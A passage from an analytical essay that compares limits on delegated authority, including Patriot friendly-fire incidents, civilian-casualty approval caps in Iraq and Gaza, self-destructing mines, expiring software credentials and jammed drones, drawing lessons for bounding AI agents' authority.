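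According to the RAF findings, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, and a proper link to headquarters might have too. Either would have given the Patriot crew evidence beyond the computer's first classification. Another operator looking at the same symbol would have had no new evidence. In the F/A-18 case, several people at three sites agreed, which made the error more convincing.

People can also misidentify aircraft when they have more control. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, attributes this to commanders being overloaded by simultaneous threats, and argues that better automation that combined their data might have prevented it. Work still considers the ability to return Patriot to human control especially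 important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Both views make sense if the person has time and an independent source of information, because a person without them mostly approves what the machine has already judged.

### The risk of missing a real missile

Tighter criteria might have let real missiles through. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, but a crew in the war's first days couldn't know that none would. If Iraq had possessed an unexpected type of anti-radiation missile, criteria based on its known arsenal might have missed it. The missile could then have destroyed the battery's radar, leaving the troops it protected exposed to ballistic missiles.

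Even so, the case for narrowing this class seems strong. The hit from the F-16's missile disabled a radar but injured nobody. A different hit could have killed the crew, but Iraq had to launch a missile first, whereas coalition jets were passing the batteries every day.

Ballistic missiles are different, because missing one can be disastrous. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software caused that failure, but a miss caused by narrow criteria could be just as deadly. In 2003 commanders also worried about chemical warheads. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage.

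After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorisation for each shot. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the order effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily for the coalition, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board suggested a less drastic restriction, safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor protects a jet because of where it is flying, so the jet depends less on its transponder or on the computer's classification. But an enemy who learned the route could send a missile along it, so commanders would have to change corridors or accept some risk.

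Cruise missiles make the choice harder because they can fly much like aircraft, so criteria that excluded anything flying like a jet could exclude them too. Patriots couldn't handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles in 2003, according to *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) by Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information. US forces again shot down a friendly aircraft in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports. Both aviators ejected safely.

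## Numerical limits on expected civilian deaths in air strikes

In some armed forces, the number of civilians a planned air strike is expected to kill determines who must approve it. Staff officers estimate that number. If the estimate is below a set limit, a lower-ranking commander may approve the strike, and if it is above the limit, the request goes to someone more senior.

A cap on expected civilian deaths limits human officers, whether or not the weapon has any autonomy. It resembles an AI agent's budget because somebody sets the number in advance. Soldiers and journalists have described in detail how such caps loosened during wars.

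### The threshold in Iraq in 2003

During the US invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorize any target with an estimate above 30 civilian casualties, according to a Human Rights Watch passage reprinted in the ICRC's casebook. Planners estimated casualties with a computer model, which also helped them choose the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day. A planner whose first estimate was 40 could therefore get below 30 by making the strike safer, for example by using a smaller bomb or attacking when the offices next door were empty.

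Commanders sent Rumsfeld more than 50 strikes above the threshold and he approved them all, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2003) in its account of a July 2003 military briefing. Coalition aircraft carried out over 20,000 strikes in the three-week invasion, so roughly one in 400 reached him. Common Dreams (2009) puts the threshold at 50 deaths, but also says the referred strikes were expected to kill up to 50 people each. Most of those strikes would not have needed his approval under a threshold of 50, so 30 is more plausible.

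Rumsfeld approved every request, perhaps because commanders referred only the strikes they thought he would accept and dropped or redesigned the rest. In that case, the threshold had most of its effect before any request reached him. Or he may have been willing to approve any strike he was sent. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many strikes planners abandoned or changed to avoid a referral. More than 50 strikes with more than 30 expected deaths each add up to over 1,500 expected deaths, and the threshold set no limit on that total.

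In the later war against Islamic State, the US commander could approve strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians without asking Central Command, the headquarters above him. *The US Decision To Kill More Civilians in Iraq and Syria* (2016), a commentary citing USA Today, dates this rule to autumn 2015 and describes it as a loosening. The Cipher Brief reports that in December 2016 the next commander gained the power to delegate approval of certain strikes to lower levels. A military spokesman said that every strike still had to meet the same standard.

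The caps of 10 and 30 expected deaths aren't directly comparable, because one rule sent strikes to the defense secretary for approval and the other sent them to a regional headquarters. A military can loosen a cap by raising the number or by letting more junior officers approve strikes within the same cap.

### Israel's limits after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostage. The Israeli military changed its rules for air strikes within hours, according to a New York Times investigation published on 26 December 2024. Country News reports that the Times interviewed over 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped choose or check targets.

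The new rules let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each, according to a Reuters summary of the investigation in Dawn. They also let officers attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, when previously the fighters had to be alone outside, as Nukta explains. The two changes reinforced each other, because a strike on a fighter's family apartment block could be expected to kill most of the 20 civilians allowed, while a strike on him alone in a field might be expected to kill almost none.

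The military accepted a risk of more than 100 civilian deaths in some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, according to Common Dreams. The same article says that an order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and it presents this as the removal of an earlier limit. The Reuters summary says that the military removed its daily limit and mentions no replacement, which suggests that the 500 limit was later dropped too.

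The military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said it had consistently used lawful means and methods. It also pointed out that Hamas embeds itself among civilians, The Forward reports. The military doesn't dispute that it loosened the rules, but the exact numbers come from the Times's reporting.

The Forward describes one strike from the investigation, which targeted a senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. He escaped an attack in 2014 because the military gave warnings to protect civilians. In the later war the military attacked without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. A warning lowers the expected death toll but may let the target escape, so a higher cap makes it easier for officers to attack without one. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters,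 Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the newspaper used the monitoring group's data to show the effect of the new policy, including 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for their documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One interviewee says that the military approved a strike expected to kill as many as 500 civilians. The military called this "completely false" and said it had never approved a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that number, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026). The military added that nobody could verify the interviewee's service or role, and that people, not AI systems, select targets and approve strikes. The denial concerns a single strike, whereas the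 500 in the newspaper's investigation was a total for a day, and it doesn't address the limit of 20.

Abraham and Szor conclude that the purpose of the campaign was to kill civilians. The military rejects this. A high cap can't settle the question, because officers might set one out of indifference or because they thought the targets were worth the civilian deaths.

### The estimate behind the number

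The cap is a fixed number, but officers compare it with an estimate of civilian deaths, and they can change how they estimate. If the staff adopted a method that halved every estimate, it would allow the same strikes as an order raising the cap from 20 to 40, but the change would be less obvious because the cap would still be 20.

Suppose 60 people normally live in a building. A cautious planner assumes that all 60 are at home, so the strike needs senior approval. Another planner reads that three-quarters of the district's residents have fled, multiplies 60 by a quarter and gets 15, which a mid-ranking officer may approve. But the people who stayed may have gathered in the sturdiest buildings, and this one may now hold 80. The second planner can make this mistake in good faith, because an accurate average for a district can be badly wrong for one building.

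The New York Times investigation found that the Israeli military relied on what the Reuters summary calls a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. An interviewee in the documentary describes software that let users select a building on a neighbourhood map and see how many people a strike might harm. A reserve colonel and pilot who hadn't seen the film gives a more reassuring account in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026). The colonel says that aircraft may scan the area for people before a strike, and that aircrews can delay it or change the bomb. These checks could detect people in the street, but people indoors are harder to see from above.

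On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander who was in a tunnel under several large buildings. *IDF Veterans* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises testimony about the strike that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. The planners didn't know which building Biari was under, so they decided to bring down all the buildings above the tunnel. They didn't evacuate the residents because doing so might have let him escape. The request went up to the chief of staff, and the strike was approved.

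Reports of the testimony disagree about the estimate. Wilkins gives roughly 100 people killed or wounded, but also says that intelligence officials expected hundreds of casualties. Haberler's *İsrailli askerler Gazze'de sivillerin binalarını bombalama talimatını itiraf etti* (2026), a Turkish report, gives 250 to 300. One veteran put the eventual death toll at around 250, while Airwars counted at least 126 civilians killed, 69 of them children.

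If the estimate was 100 and the veteran's toll is right, the chief of staff was asked about a far less deadly strike than the one that took place, and a better model would have helped. If the estimate was 250 to 300, it was about right and the military went ahead anyway, so a better model would not have helped.

An auditor could look for gaming by listing the estimates. Many strikes at 18 or 19 expected civilian deaths and hardly any at 21 or 22 would suggest that planners were adjusting their figures to stay under a cap of 20. But planners might have lowered the estimates honestly by choosing smaller bombs, as they could in 2003, so the auditor would have to compare the estimates with the number of civilians killed.

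A comparison of expected and actual civilian deaths is only as reliable as the count of the dead. The New York Times investigated the US air war against Islamic State and found that the military had dismissed many reports of civilian deaths with little evaluation. The military counted 1,417 civilians killed in Iraq and Syria, and the newspaper found hundreds of uncounted deaths in a sample of cases that also included Afghanistan. If a military misses deaths after a strike, its estimates look more accurate than they are, and it has less reason to correct them.

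Estimating civilian deaths well also takes staff. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also let lower-level commanders authorize lethal force. Those commanders could then approve attacks with less help in finding out who was nearby. Senior officers had advised keeping the programme, and the Pentagon may restore part of it, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). The Pentagon has since accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars,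 2026). Planners could learn from a comparison of those deaths with the estimates made before the strikes.

### Limits per strike and limits per day

A cap on each strike doesn't limit the total. Suppose officers may approve any strike expected to kill up to 20 civilians, and in one day they approve twenty strikes expected to kill 15 each. Every strike is within the cap, but the expected total is 300 deaths. If the military also had a daily cap of 200, the officers could approve thirteen of these strikes, for a total of 195, and would have to refer the fourteenth.

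Officers can also avoid a per-strike cap by splitting an attack, much as a purchasing agent can split a payment that is too large. An attack on two neighbouring buildings with 30 expected deaths needs a referral, but two separate attacks with 15 each don't. A daily cap counts the expected deaths from both attacks, provided that all the officers who approve strikes share one up-to-date record.

Israel's reported limits show how much a daily cap can matter. With a daily limit of 500 expected civilian deaths, officers could approve at most 25 strikes a day if each was expected to kill 20 civilians, the maximum per strike. Without the daily limit, the number of strikes depended on how many targets, aircraft and bombs the military had. Haaretz's sources say the number of targets was growing. According to Wilkins, one veteran said untrained reservists searched for minor Hamas members, and another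 said the military was attacking Hamas drivers.

A daily cap has its own drawbacks. Officers might use it up on drivers in the morning and have to refer an urgent strike in the afternoon, even one expected to kill a single civilian. They might also treat the cap of 500 as a quota. The count also resets each day, so the cap would still allow 15,000 expected deaths in a month.

### Thresholds that turn into allowances

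If 20 expected civilian deaths is a referral threshold, it determines only who decides on a strike. A mid-ranking officer looking at a strike with 18 expected deaths still has to ask whether the target is worth 18 lives, and should often refuse. If 20 is instead an allowance, it determines what is permitted, and the officer approves the strike because 18 is less than 20.

The same written rule can apply whether officers still weigh each strike below the threshold or simply approve it. An officer with a long queue of targets can compare two numbers in a second, whereas weighing a target against the people around it takes time and knowledge. Superiors may also ask questions only about strikes above the threshold. Outsiders describe the number differently too. The interviewee quoted by Ynet describes an estimate of the harm, while Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* describes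 a "NAZA number" for each strike as the civilian deaths the military deems acceptable. Records of how often officers refused strikes expected to kill fewer than 20 civilians would show how they used the threshold.

Sending a strike to a senior officer for approval doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. Before the Jabalia strike, one veteran said, the planners couldn't get any more intelligence about Biari's location, and others were telling them that he was killing soldiers at that moment. A chief of staff asked to approve the strike would have had much the same information and felt the same pressure. As with the Patriot operators, adding another person helps little without new evidence or more time. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, took the strike as a sign that Israel tolerated several times more civilian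 casualties than the United States had in its war against Islamic State. But a strike that went to the high command is better evidence of what senior officers would accept to kill one commander than of what junior officers approved every day.

The law sets no fixed number. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the treaty wording quoted by the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Commanders have to judge this for each strike. Three expected deaths could be excessive if the target is a driver. Forty might not be if the strike would stop a missile about to hit a city. If officers start to rate a target more highly, they can justify more deaths without changing either the cap or the estimate of civilian deaths. One veteran recalled that a few weeks before the Jabalia strike, Biari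 hadn't been one of the unit's assigned intelligence targets.

A count of deaths also leaves out harm that the law includes. Chatham House (2018) lists injury, disease and damage to civilian property and the natural environment, and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. A strike on a water plant might kill nobody at once but make thousands of people ill.

The Practical Guide says that lawyers should judge an attack by an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when they planned it. A commander who expected five civilian deaths in good faith may have acted lawfully even if fifty civilians died. That protection is weaker if the commander knew that the model used to estimate deaths often undercounted them.

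The law judges each attack separately, so it sets no daily limit on expected civilian deaths. If each of the twenty strikes in the example was proportionate, all twenty were lawful, despite the 300 expected deaths. Only the military's own policy could cap the day's expected deaths at 200, and the commanders who set such a limit can also remove it, as Israeli commanders reportedly did in October 2023.

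## Mines that disarm themselves and credentials that expire

Once a weapon is in use, a time limit built into it is harder to remove than a cap on expected deaths, which commanders can lift in the middle of a war. Governments agreed on such time limits for sea mines more than a century ago.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Its first article, in the U.S. State Department's published text, forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they miss their target.

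For a drifting mine, the one-hour limit also restricts the area of danger. In a two-knot current, the mine travels two nautical miles before it must be harmless. The rules for anchored mines and torpedoes depend on an event instead of elapsed time. An anchored mine may stay live for years in a known position, but not after it drifts into waters where nobody expects it.

The treaty had large gaps. States without suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline, and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. According to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since, though it influenced customary law. The treaty also covers only contact mines, not modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it.

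### A reliability standard for land mines

Mines that never expire can remain dangerous after a war ends. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than 50%, to 1,602, as civilians returned after the fall of the Assad government.

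*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on land mines and booby-traps, limits how many remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to expire. Aircraft or artillery scatter these mines to injure people on foot. They must be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

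Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, all of them activate and nobody sets one off. The standard allows up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after 30 days, and up to ten to still be working after 120 days.

The backup is called self-deactivation. The mine needs some component, such as a battery, that runs out permanently. This is safer than self-destruction, which needs a timer and a detonator to work at the end of the mine's life and leaves the mine live if either fails. If the battery fails early, the mine is disabled sooner than planned.

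But a dead mine still contains explosive. After 120 days, a clearance team could face 1,000 intact mines of which only ten work, and it would have to treat them all as live because they look the same. Mines that never activated, which the standard doesn't count, would add to the work.

To get from 1,000 mines to ten, the backup must work in 99% of the mines whose self-destruct device has failed. A designer who finds that the backup fails in 1% of ordinary mines can multiply that by the 10% self-destruct failure rate to get one in 1,000 only if the two failures are independent. Deep cold, for example, might stall a timer and also make a battery drain more slowly, so that a mine that should have stopped working for good in winter works again in spring.

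The standard is also hard to verify by testing. To be 95% confident that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, testers would need to try about 3,000 mines and find none working. Pentagon officials put the chance that a US anti-personnel mine would stay active past its set period at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). Confirming that figure with the same confidence would require testing about 500,000 mines without a failure. The officials' number therefore probably comes at least partly from multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, which again assumes that the parts fail independently.

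The rules are looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an effective mechanism to disable themselves only "to the extent feasible". They should stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. No sensor can detect when that happens, so the army has to guess in advance and set a timer.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand needn't expire if the army marks, fences and watches the area, and clears it before leaving. People then enforce a limit on area in place of a limit on time. But if enemy action forces the army out, the protocol excuses it from these duties, and the mines stay live and unguarded.

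### How self-destruct devices performed in Lebanon

The most detailed field evidence concerns the M85, which is an Israeli submunition, not a mine. An artillery shell releases 49 of them in the air, and each should explode when it lands. If one doesn't, a slow-burning fuse should destroy it shortly afterwards. Armies that stocked the M85 said that fewer than 1% failed.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled with M85 submunitions in 2006. At the three sites with enough evidence for a firm failure rate, at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% of the submunitions had failed. At a 10% failure rate, each shell leaves about five unexploded submunitions, compared with about one for every two shells at 1%.

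The researchers chose their sites from places where people had reported duds, so strikes that left none were missing from the sample. This bias alone can't explain much of the gap. If the true rate were 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds, and omitting those shells would raise the apparent rate only to about 2.6%. Badly contaminated sites may also have been easier to notice, so the average across Lebanon could still be below 10%. Inter Press Service reported in 2007 that independent studies in real conditions put the rate at 5 to 10%. A clearance group estimated 1.5 to 3% at another site after a limited search, but expected to find more duds there.

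Other choices in the study lowered its figures. King and colleagues left out duds from shells that failed to open properly, including 43 from three shells at one site. They also considered the conditions favourable, because the ground was mostly hard and the gun crews were under little pressure.

Many of the duds had damage that disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device. Some had collided with other submunitions or been hit by fragments before they finished arming. In others, a faulty explosive component seems to have disabled both mechanisms. If each mechanism failed 10% of the time, independent failures would produce 1% duds, but shared causes could raise the rate to as much as 10%.

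Testing missed part of the problem because testers usually fired the submunitions onto hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always worked and the self-destruct device was hardly ever needed. British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%, which would have meant about 760 duds from the 102,802 M85s they fired. A bomb disposal expert who worked there recalled finding two to four duds per shell, which would imply a total of between 4,000 and 8,000. Nobody kept systematic records, so the higher estimate relies on one person's memory.

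Self-destruct devices may still have helped. The UN-backed clearance centre in Lebanon thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all the submunitions used there, most of which were older American types without such devices. King and colleagues caution that differences in age, storage and manufacture could partly explain the M85's lower failure rate.

The 10% figure doesn't apply directly to mines, because the M85 has to arm itself while falling from a spinning shell and its self-destruct device must act almost at once. A mine's timer may run for days after landing. The danger of trusting test results probably does apply to mines, as does the danger of counting a backup as independent when one blow can break both mechanisms.

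Even a low failure rate leaves many duds when large numbers of cluster munitions are used. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, calculates that a 1% rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. The organisation, which clears cluster munitions and campaigns against them, re-released the study in September 2025 after Lithuania left the treaty banning them. It argues that no newer design changes the study's main conclusions.

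### Landmine policy in 2025 and 2026

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Treaty, bans all anti-personnel mines, even those that self-destruct. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it because of the threat from Russia. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026, and 162 members remain, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five countries still belong to Amended Protocol II, so its reliability figures now set the standard for any anti-personnel mines they scatter.

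Ukraine says it has suspended the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ends. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls this unlawful. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war. Its drafters made the limit hardest to drop when a government would most want to, a protection that Israel's casualty caps lacked.

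The United States never joined the ban. In December 2025 it ended a policy that barred its forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, according to The Washington Post's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Under an interim policy from the Department of War (2025), every mine that US forces use must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup self-deactivation feature. The policy sets no express geographic limits and lets the commanders of major regional commands authorize the mines' use.

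The interim policy therefore keeps a limit on time but leaves limits on area to the rules for each operation. This makes the self-destruct mechanism more important, and The Washington Post reports that ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates. The policy requires the services to keep checking the reliability of their stocks. Officials had 90 days to recommend a permanent policy, but none seems to have replaced the interim one.

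The Department of War also encourages the services to look at systems that operators can activate remotely and switch off when the threat passes. Such a system could end the danger well before day 30 if the radio signal gets through, and a timer would still be useful in case it doesn't.

In March 2026, images appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines in a residential area near Shiraz, in southern Iran. Four munitions experts identified them for The Washington Post (2026). The United States is the only country in the war known to have the system that scatters them, but its military declined to comment, according to the CBS News report *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people, and state media said some had exploded after people handled them.

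Crews can set these mines to self-destruct after a chosen period, such as four hours, The War Zone reports. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that one could explode hours or days after landing, beside somebody who didn't know it was there. A shorter setting gives people less time to set off a mine by accident, but every mine that works properly still explodes. If the mines deactivated themselves instead, there would be no blast, but intact explosives would be left in the street.

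Laying mines is also becoming more automated. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) describes trials of an autonomous version of a dispenser that can spread 960 mines over 32 acres. If 10% of a full load failed to self-destruct, 96 mines would remain, or three per acre.

### Leases, tickets and tokens

Software engineers, too, use expiry because they may be unable to reach whoever holds an authority. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A copy is safe to use only while the original stays the same. The server therefore grants each computer a lease, which guarantees that nobody can change the file for a fixed period without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. Gray and Cheriton found that leases of around ten seconds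 worked well, so a crashed computer would delay everyone else by only a few seconds.

Kerberos, a login system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed in the 1980s, makes people's access expire. A user enters a password once and receives a ticket, which the user's programs use to get further tickets for file servers, printers and other services. The first ticket originally lasted eight hours, about one working day. Encryption prevents the user from changing the expiry time. Later versions let a user renew a ticket up to a final deadline, but the issuer can refuse to renew a ticket reported stolen.

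Many web services now issue short-lived access tokens to apps and AI agents. An agent that manages a calendar, for example, sends its token with each request. In a common design, the calendar service checks the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. The technical standard for this type of token recommends a lifetime of an hour or less. The agent may also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens.

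A website's certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Until March 2026, industry rules allowed a certificate to last up to 398 days. The maximum is now 200 days and will fall to 47 in 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last about six days.

The alternative to expiry is revocation, which means withdrawing an authority early. To revoke access to a copied file, a message has to reach the computer that holds the copy. To revoke an access token, a message has to reach every service that would accept the token, or each service has to check with the issuer on every request. Expiry needs no message, because the end time is already part of the grant.

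Many browsers have accepted a certificate when they couldn't check whether its issuer had revoked it, because otherwise a fault at the issuer could block thousands of sites. A thief who had stolen a certificate and controlled the victim's connection could therefore block the check and keep using the certificate after it was revoked. This stops working once the certificate expires, because the browser reads the expiry date from the certificate itself. Industry rules no longer require issuers to provide revocation information for certificates that last a week or less.

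Expiry can also serve as a slow form of revocation. An issuer that discovers a theft can stop renewing the token, and the thief loses access when the current one expires. The delay is never longer than the token's lifetime, which is the main reason to make that lifetime short.

### How long a token should last

An agent that works around the clock must renew a 15-minute token 96 times a day, and a thief who copies the token can use it for at most 15 minutes. A 24-hour token needs only one renewal a day but gives the thief up to 24 hours. If theft is equally likely at any moment, the thief gets half the maximum on average, which is seven and a half minutes for the shorter token and twelve hours for the longer one.

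The number of renewals is rarely a serious obstacle. A company with 10,000 such agents would need 960,000 renewals a day, or about 11 per second. Dependence on the issuer is a bigger problem. If the issuer is down for longer than a token lasts, every agent stops. A shorter outage stops only the agents whose tokens expire during it. The table assumes that agents renew only at expiry and that their expiry times are evenly spread.

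| Token lifetime | Renewals per day | Longest use by a thief | Agents stopped by a 10-minute outage | Agents stopped by a two-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96 | 15 minutes | 67% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 1 hour | 17% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 1 | 24 hours | 0.7% | 8% |

Renewing early removes part of this problem. An agent that replaces its 15-minute token every five minutes always has at least ten minutes left, so a ten-minute outage wouldn't stop it. This takes 288 renewals a day, but a stolen token still expires within 15 minutes. A two-hour outage would outlast any 15-minute token, however often the agent renewed it, so a company that needs its agents to keep working has to make the issuer more reliable or accept longer-lived tokens.

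A thief can also keep access for longer than 15 minutes. Someone who steals the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens until the issuer notices, and malicious software on the agent's machine can copy each new token as it arrives. Some services check a token only when a connection opens, so a thief who connects in the fourteenth minute might stay connected for hours. Services also often allow for differences between clocks. Kerberos on Windows allows five minutes by default, and the same allowance would let a 15-minute token work for 20 minutes.

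At one request per second, a thief could make 900 requests with a stolen token in 15 minutes, and a single one might be enough to transfer money or copy a customer list. Short lifetimes give better protection against somebody who finds the token later. If an agent accidentally writes a 15-minute token into a log file on Monday, the token will no longer work for a thief who reads the log on Tuesday.

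### Who carries out the expiry

Each mine has to disarm itself, so ten thousand mines need ten thousand mechanisms that can survive the landing and the weather. The officer's missile in the earlier example also has to carry its own thirty-minute clock. Negotiators in Geneva have included self-deactivation in draft rules on autonomous weapons.

Token expiry, by contrast, is a form of external enforcement, so it works even if the holder is hostile. A thief can keep the token, copy it or set back the clock on the stolen laptop, but the service will still compare the expiry time with its own clock and refuse the request.

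Leases on files are more like mines, because the server can't stop a computer from reading its own old copy. The computer has to check the time and stop itself. Gray and Cheriton pointed out that a computer with a slow clock may go on using a lease after it has ended by the server's clock, while a fast clock only makes it give up the lease early and send more messages. Designers can therefore make the computer stop slightly before the lease ends by the server's clock. An army could similarly set mines to expire a day before it expects civilians to return, though this wouldn't help with a mine whose timer had broken.

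If a programmer forgets to include the expiry check, the server will accept every expired token, not just 10% of them. But a tester can discover the mistake with one expired token, and the programmer can then fix it for all tokens at once, whereas nobody can send a software update to 10,000 mines lying in a field.

### Where stopping does harm

Automatic expiry is safe only where the system can safely stop working. In December 2018, a certificate in Ericsson's network software reached an expiry date that somebody had set in advance and then overlooked. Without any attack, the expiry cut off mobile data for customers of O2, a British phone company with about 32 million users on its network.

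An AI agent can also lose its authority halfway through a job. Suppose it takes a clinic's booking system offline to install an update, and its token expires before it can restart the system. The expiry prevents further misuse of the token, but patients can't book appointments. A token that lasted longer would help here, but it would also give anyone who stole it more time to use it. A safer solution is to have a separate program, with its own narrow permission, restore the old version if the update doesn't finish.

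A minefield that destroys itself on day 30 can leave the troops behind it exposed. The army can't renew the mines already there, so it has to lay new ones to extend the protection. Keeping 1,000 mines in place for 120 days would take four batches of 30-day mines, and at the protocol's 10% limit, up to 400 of the 4,000 could fail to self-destruct. Each renewal of a minefield may therefore add to the explosives in the ground, whereas renewing a token 96 times a day leaves nothing dangerous behind.

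Expiry also doesn't undo earlier actions. If the traveller's payment authority ends on Friday, Thursday's purchase still stands, and files that an agent deleted at 11:50 aren't restored when its token expires at noon.

An agent can sometimes use a short-lived token to create access that outlasts the token. If the token allows it to add user accounts or schedule future tasks, the agent, or someone who stole the token, could within 15 minutes create an account that never expires. To prevent this, a service can refuse to issue any credential that would outlast the one used to request it. In Kerberos, for example, a ticket for a file server can't outlast the login ticket the user exchanged for it.

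## What a weapon or agent may do after its link or sensors fail

A weapon's radio link or sensors can fail at any time, whereas a timer ends the weapon's authority at a moment its user chose. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what the weapon may do after such a failure. Drone crews in Ukraine see the results of that decision every day, because both armies jam each other's drones.

### What jammed drones do in Ukraine

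Many drones crash when their link is jammed, and The Gaze reports that jamming has brought down thousands early. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which leaves no radio signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Few public reports, if any, describe attack drones that fly home when jammed. Manufacturers build most attack drones for one-way trips, and crews don't want a live warhead flying back to them.

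Other drones continue to a target that a person has already chosen. The pilot marks an object on the video feed, and the onboard computer keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by Russian forces, from a Ukrainian drone that locked onto a target and flew on after losing its signal. A pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away, and said the drone would never have reached it without the guidance. According to Trench Art, Ukrainian units adopted the technology on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in mid-range ones in 2026.

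How often it works is less certain. UNITED24 Media reports that one company advertises software optimised for areas with active jamming, but an advertisement doesn't show how often the software hits its target. Industry figures in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* say such software often still needs improvement.

With lock-on, a person chooses the target. Michael Carey, head of the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the human's role often ends hundreds of metres before impact. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which leaves little time for anything to change between the pilot's decision and the strike.

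Larger drones may lose contact much earlier. Ukrainian special forces have mid-range drones that switch to map-matching when the link to the operator fails, according to Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026). A Ukrainian ministry says a computer takes over its long-range drones for the final approach and searches the video for military equipment (summarised in Euromaidan Press, 2026). If a planner chose only a depot as the target, the software may be choosing which vehicle in it to hit.

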